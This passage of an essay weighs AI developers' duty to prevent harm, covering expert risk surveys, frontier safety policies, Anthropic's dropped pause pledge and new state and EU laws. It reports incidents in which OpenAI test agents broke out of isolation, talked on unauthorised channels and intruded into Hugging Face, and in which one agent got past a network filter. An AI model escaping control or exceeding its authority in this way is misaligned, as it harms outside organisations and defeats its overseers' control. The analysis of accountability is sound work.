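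The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to cyberattacks, mass unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they rated seven groups' responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), and rated each group's vulnerability on a similar scale.

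| Group | Typical median for responsibility | Typical median for vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | Not summarised |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |

The experts thus gave most responsibility to groups other than the one most exposed to harm. The findings are less clear about AI users, who fall in between. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

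On average, the experts also put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

These probabilities deserve caution. The experts were not trained forecasters, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Experts who worry most about AI may also have been more likely to take part. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

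The responsibility ratings cannot settle whether developers have a moral duty, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence and did not ask about the three separately. One expert might give developers a 5 because they ought to act, and another because only they know how to. Saeri and colleagues also say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not resolve. They did not ask which precautions would work.

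Even so, the study matters for foreseeability. FitzPatrick's test allows a developer the excuse that nobody in her field had reason to suspect the danger, but she can hardly use it now that so many specialists have put these risks in writing. She may still be unable to foresee exactly how a harm will come about.

### Dividing the work

The term "developers" covers people with very different powers. The duties below follow from what each person can control. No single study has tested them.

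| Who | What they can usually control | What prevention asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Training, tests and how they report the results | Look for dangerous behaviour, and say what the tests did not cover |
| Managers | Budgets, deadlines, bonuses and releases | Give the tests enough time, answer warnings and delay a release if necessary |
| Deployers, who put a developer's model to use | What the model may access and who watches it | Set limits, check the model's behaviour and stop it if it goes wrong |
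| Users | Their instructions and whether they act on the answers | Heed warnings, and correct or report failures they notice |

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) allocate preventive duties similarly. They examined incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules, and used a method from criminology to identify who controls the offender, the target and the setting. They give developers the primary duty in most types of incident, because developers control how they train, reward and monitor their models. Deployers and the outside firms that run tests must isolate the test environment properly and state which systems are off limits. Whoever operates an agent is responsible for its instructions and permissions. Websites that host code or files also share responsibility because they can verify accounts and block suspicious ones.

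In this scheme, the AI system has no duty to prevent harm, because it does not control the conditions that produced its behaviour. Saying "the model should have refused" therefore criticises the people who trained it. Lemieux and Abouzeid also point out that being able to prevent a harm does not prove a duty to prevent it. For example, a hospital is not at fault for an attack just because better passwords might have stopped it.

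Their categories leave out what happens inside a company. A researcher is usually the first to notice a danger, but her manager decides whether she has time to investigate it. If the manager allows only two days for testing, the researcher is responsible for much less and the manager for more. The researcher still has to say that two days were not enough, and if she signs a report calling the tests thorough, she has helped to hide the problem.

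Deployers know things that developers don't. A hospital knows that its night staff are tired and will probably accept whatever a program suggests, so it is better placed than the developer to require a second opinion. Because the hospital cannot examine how the model was trained, it depends on the developer to disclose known weaknesses. The developer in turn depends on the hospital to report new ones.

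Users have the least control but still have duties. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades responsibility by stage, from making a model to using it, and gives users a duty to follow warnings and step in when the system shows signs of failure. For example, a user who sees an agent deleting the wrong files should stop it. The paper also argues that, because competition drives developers to learn from releasing products, resources should shift from preventive safety towards care after release and quick compensation for victims.

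Care after release and prompt compensation for victims are necessary, but they are a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible or affects people who never used the product. Competition may tempt a developer to test less, but it does not reduce the risk to other people.

### When other people misuse the system

Criminals can use AI to write malware or deceive people, which its developers may never have intended. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss civilian AI that people use in wars and other conflicts. They argue that developers are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, even those they did not intend.

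Developers cannot escape responsibility for foreseeable harm by refusing to think about it, any more than someone who throws a rock at another person's head can. Military use of civilian AI is easy to foresee. Trusilo and Danks mention that the company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on a freely available language model from EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. But general-purpose models are meant to be adapted to many tasks, so their makers can expect some of those tasks to be harmful.

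Foreseeability alone seems too broad a test of a developer's responsibility for misuse. Everybody can foresee that someone will hit a person with a hammer, but nobody blames the manufacturer. Trusilo and Danks answer that AI is different because it can make so many other technologies more powerful. This partly answers the objection, but it also matters how much the product adds to what a criminal could already do, how bad the result could be, and whether the maker could prevent it without spoiling the product for everyone else. A hammer lets an attacker do little more than a brick would, and no manufacturer can make one that drives nails but cannot hurt anybody. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon adds much more, and its developer may be able to block that help while leaving most other uses alone.

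Trusilo and Danks propose three precautions that could reduce developers' responsibility for military use. Developers can have people with different kinds of expertise test what a system could do in a conflict. They can hide a digital watermark in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can trace the model's origin. They can also monitor how people use the model and report conflict-related uses. Testing is the most useful for prevention, since a watermark mainly helps investigators after someone has misused the model. Testing and monitoring make just as much sense for fraud or cyberattacks as for conflict.

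The person who misuses a model remains responsible for what she does. A developer might argue in court that her deliberate act breaks the legal connection between its product and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only in narrow circumstances. The developer would have to identify the user and prove that she had "jailbroken" the model, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. It might also have to show that its safeguards had been good enough, so the defence would cover only sophisticated attacks. This limit is fair, because a developer should not escape liability when someone exploits its weak safeguards. It is also consistent with Kiener's view that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

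How a developer releases a model affects which precautions remain possible. If users reach the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for misuse, block an account and repair a safeguard the same day. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and it can't monitor the copies or take them back. Publishing can still be reasonable, since it lets outsiders study the model and build on it, but the developer has to look for dangerous uses first, including what someone could do after removing the safeguards.

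## Have AI companies and lawmakers made prevention binding?

Several AI companies have published frontier safety policies, which set out in advance which dangers a company tests its most capable models for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The companies do this in advance because managers who wait until a model is finished to decide how much danger to accept will be under pressure to release it.

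Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that uses what it calls if-then commitments. For example, a company might test how much a model could help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon, and decide how much help would be too much. If the model reaches that threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

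Tests often can't settle how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In doubtful cases it added the safeguards anyway, as a developer should when it can neither confirm nor rule out a serious danger.

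### Who can change the rules?

A policy binds a company only if outsiders can check compliance and the company cannot rewrite the policy at will. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
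| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| Who checks | Outside reviewers in some cases, and a yearly outside check of procedure | The internal group, and outside testers if the company thinks a release warrants them | Mainly internal reviewers |
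| Who can change the rules | The board, after consulting a trust | The company | The company |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules about outside checks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic must review the report if a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, approves the reviewers and can ask for a review at other times.

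Much of the checking is still internal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal it had set for January 2027. The goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of part of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. That may catch mistakes, but it is not an independent review.

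All three companies can change their own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One strengthened the trust's powers, and two revised the threshold for automated AI research. Collingridge would want companies to be able to correct bad rules, but this freedom also lets them relax a good rule as soon as it becomes expensive to follow.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

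In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this amounted to a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's reasons were that tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act together, that the American government had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards later models might need. For example, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have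 kept its pledge by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic's main argument for no longer binding itself to safety pauses was that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

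Anthropic's current policy makes narrower promises. The company will delay development if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. The public probably most needs a promise when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, but in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

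The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens even if he later wanted to. A policy cannot bind a company in this way if the company can change it on its own.

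The critics are right about the promise. Anyone could foresee in 2023 that Anthropic would have competitors, and a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Those who joined because of the pledge have a reasonable complaint. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly and before it reached the levels at which it thought it could not comply. Van de Poel and Sand think people should not promise what they cannot deliver, and on that view Anthropic's main mistake was making the pledge unconditional.

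The argument about competitors is the replaceability excuse on a larger scale. If every company relies on it, none will pause.

### What happens when a company reaches a threshold?

Anthropic soon had to apply its revised rules. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because all the other dangers could then arrive much sooner. The company counts the threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement.

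In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two studies of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

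The second study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

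On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. Zinner points out that Anthropic had admitted in its filings a week earlier that it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only afterwards.

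Under the policy, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to record all its critical development work, search the records for threats, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish its findings for outside review. These measures are useful, but Anthropic decides when they are good enough.

METR's studies show what an outside reviewer can and cannot do. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public and could state that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other companies how to develop AI faster. That is a good reason to keep them from the public, but Anthropic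 could still show them to a regulator.

### What does the law require before anyone is hurt?

Lawmakers have turned parts of these voluntary policies into duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours |
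| Starts | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do harm on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which comes close to the pledge that Anthropic gave up. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the law.

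California's law leaves even more to the companies. A large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but if it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

The framework that the law enforces may also differ from a company's main public policy. Anthropic, for example, has a separate legal compliance framework. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally.

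The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban.

The American fines are small for these companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Under the European rules, it could owe up to $1.5 billion. A company might still obey the American laws to avoid bad publicity, but the fines alone give it little reason to delay a valuable product.

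These laws also cover less of what happens before release, when a model may already be dangerous. California requires large developers to submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But a model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical incident only in limited cases, such as when someone is injured or when the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in by a model to another company's computers during a test might not count.

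The state laws may not last either. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress became public. Calvin objected that it would have overridden significant parts of state law while apparently making it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a similar federal bill, the Frontier Act. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since opposed a broad override of state law.

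### An agreement without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord could still do some good in the way Davis thinks a professional code does, because a company may find it easier to pay for an auditor if it expects its competitors to do the same. But a company can see little of what happens in its competitors' laboratories, so it can't check their compliance the way an engineer can check her colleagues'. The auditors could show whether companies are complying if they published enough for the other signatories to compare. A company that ignores the accord risks only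 its reputation, whereas California can fine a company that ignores its own framework.

### What would a reasonable developer do?

Negligence law can fill some of the gaps because it can cover dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate. A person who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed her care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused her harm. Mukherjee and Chang mention in *Operational Agency* that under American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care. How this duty applies to a company that trains advanced AI is still unsettled.

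A court could look at what other developers do and what they promise in their safety policies and in agreements like the accord. It could ask which tests and safeguards were available, and compare their cost with the expected harm, as the Hand formula does. It could also consider whether the company obeyed the law, although obeying every statute does not prove that a company was careful.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest looking at the AI system too. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected data. The user never asked for this, and the developer may say she could not have foreseen it. They would treat the system's safeguards as evidence of how much care people took, and its ability to predict the results of its actions as evidence of what people could foresee. If the agent could easily have recognised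 the data as protected and nobody had given it a rule against copying such data, the developer would find it harder to argue that she took enough care or could not have foreseen the copying.

Companies might respond by writing vaguer policies, since a clear promise is easier to use against them. Vaguer wording would not help them much if courts treated a company's rules as one piece of evidence and judged its precautions for themselves. A court can find that a whole industry has been careless, as in the case of the tugboats without radios.

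In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook proposes making developers strictly liable for offences that involve harm to the public or systemic risks. This avoids the problem of defining reasonable care for these offences, and it would give a developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody else in the industry takes yet. But it would also punish a company that had done everything it could, and it might make companies less willing to report near misses.

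Negligence law is limited as a means of prevention because nobody can sue until harm has occurred. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a company whose computers were broken into might recover very little. The threat of a lawsuit affects developers' behavior only if they expect courts to take such cases seriously.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and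 data. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and found that about 700 took part in the attack.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI was also slow to recognise the intrusion. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how the company discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

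Nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack, but OpenAI did not need to know that to take precautions. Its models had already broken out of test environments, and it was now testing them, with some of their safeguards removed, on their ability to attack computers. An intrusion somewhere was therefore foreseeable under the less specific standard.

OpenAI had thought about the danger enough to isolate the models, but it relied too heavily on that isolation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is true, OpenAI already had a suitable precaution and did not use it where the danger was greatest. Testers have good reason to stop a model from refusing dangerous tasks, because they need to find out what it can do. But that doesn't justify leaving the model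 unmonitored, and using the existing monitoring would probably have been a small burden compared with the possible damage.

**Independent judgement** is harder to assess from outside. If the New York Times is right that executives dismissed warnings about weak oversight to keep releases on schedule, they followed the schedule instead of using their own judgement. The employees who gave those warnings showed the independence Bovens asks for, but they could not stop the tests.

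**Acting on a standard that others can check.** OpenAI did fairly well here after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and published a 37-page report in August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could therefore explain in detail how the agents attacked, but not how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings since May, which matters most for prevention.

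The people who ran the tests had a duty to find out what the models could do. Someone also had a duty to protect outsiders, who had not agreed to take part and would suffer if a model escaped. OpenAI later decided to centralise its response to incidents, which suggests that, as in the insulin pump case, reports had been going to different teams and nobody had put them together.

OpenAI also promised tighter controls on its research network, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It described the intrusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models' behaviour was at fault as well as the barriers around them. Stronger barriers alone would not stop the models from trying to get out.

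By contrast, Anthropic told Congress that similar incidents involving its own models were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. According to Calvin, it later withdrew that claim.

OpenAI's new precautions did not fully contain its agents. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. This time OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, acting on the warning much more quickly than it had before.

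### Why did the companies hold back?

In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the clearest example of prevention among the companies' decisions, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a specific fault it had found before the public had access to the model.

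Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also stopped using each new frontier model to research future models for the first 14 days after training, except for safety work.

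The companies may have taken these steps because they thought they owed it to the public, wanted to look responsible, or hoped to avoid stricter laws. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or can check when training begins. Amodei published his essay about the delay eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and they rose about 7% that morning. The post acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise is poor evidence of a publicity stunt.

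The same post notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, listing it among the risks to investors. Anthropic probably did delay the training, since a company that only wanted praise would hardly have announced the delay there first, and a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences. The disclosure does not show how much the delay improved safety.

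OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret because they followed embarrassing incidents, when duty, reputation and fear of regulation were all reasons to pause. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a sense of duty, since OpenAI could have released the model and hoped that nobody noticed the fault. But after the summer's intrusions, another escape would have been very damaging to OpenAI, so self-interest also explains this decision quite well.

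While it lasts, a pause protects people whatever the company's motive. Lawyers at Asilomar had warned the biologists that outsiders would regulate them if they were careless, and the warning did not make the biologists' precautions any worse. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do next. A company that holds back mainly because people are watching may go ahead when they lose interest or when a competitor takes the lead. Bovens treats responsibility as a virtue that shows in conduct over time, and a few months are too short to judge whether a company has it.

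### The case against slowing down

The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI will bring great benefits, particularly in medicine, and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first.

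Any delay uses up some of the lead that gives American companies time to be cautious. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese companies at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed. American competitors may not wait either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

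Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences its successors, but it would slow useful research as well as dangerous research. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and at that pace a 90-day wait would keep its researchers about two models behind the newest.

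Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour, since they can afford the lawyers.

Regulators can make mistakes, and the engineers' old ban on competing on price shows how a safety rule can protect incomes. But without a regulator, someone still has the power to decide. At Anthropic, it is usually the chief executive and one other officer, who face much more commercial pressure than a public official would. Lawmakers could reduce the danger Le Pogam describes by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal. They could also limit the rules to the largest developers,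 as California does, so that small companies would not need a large legal team.

The argument about China is more serious, but it applies to some delays more than others. A company that spends six weeks making its model weights harder to steal may protect its lead, because a competitor who stole them would catch up immediately. A general slowdown that only one country observed would be much harder to defend. The case against slowing down is weakest when a company has already found a fault in a particular model. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October might have kept OpenAI slightly further ahead, but customers would have been using an agent that its developer could not trust to stay within its limits.
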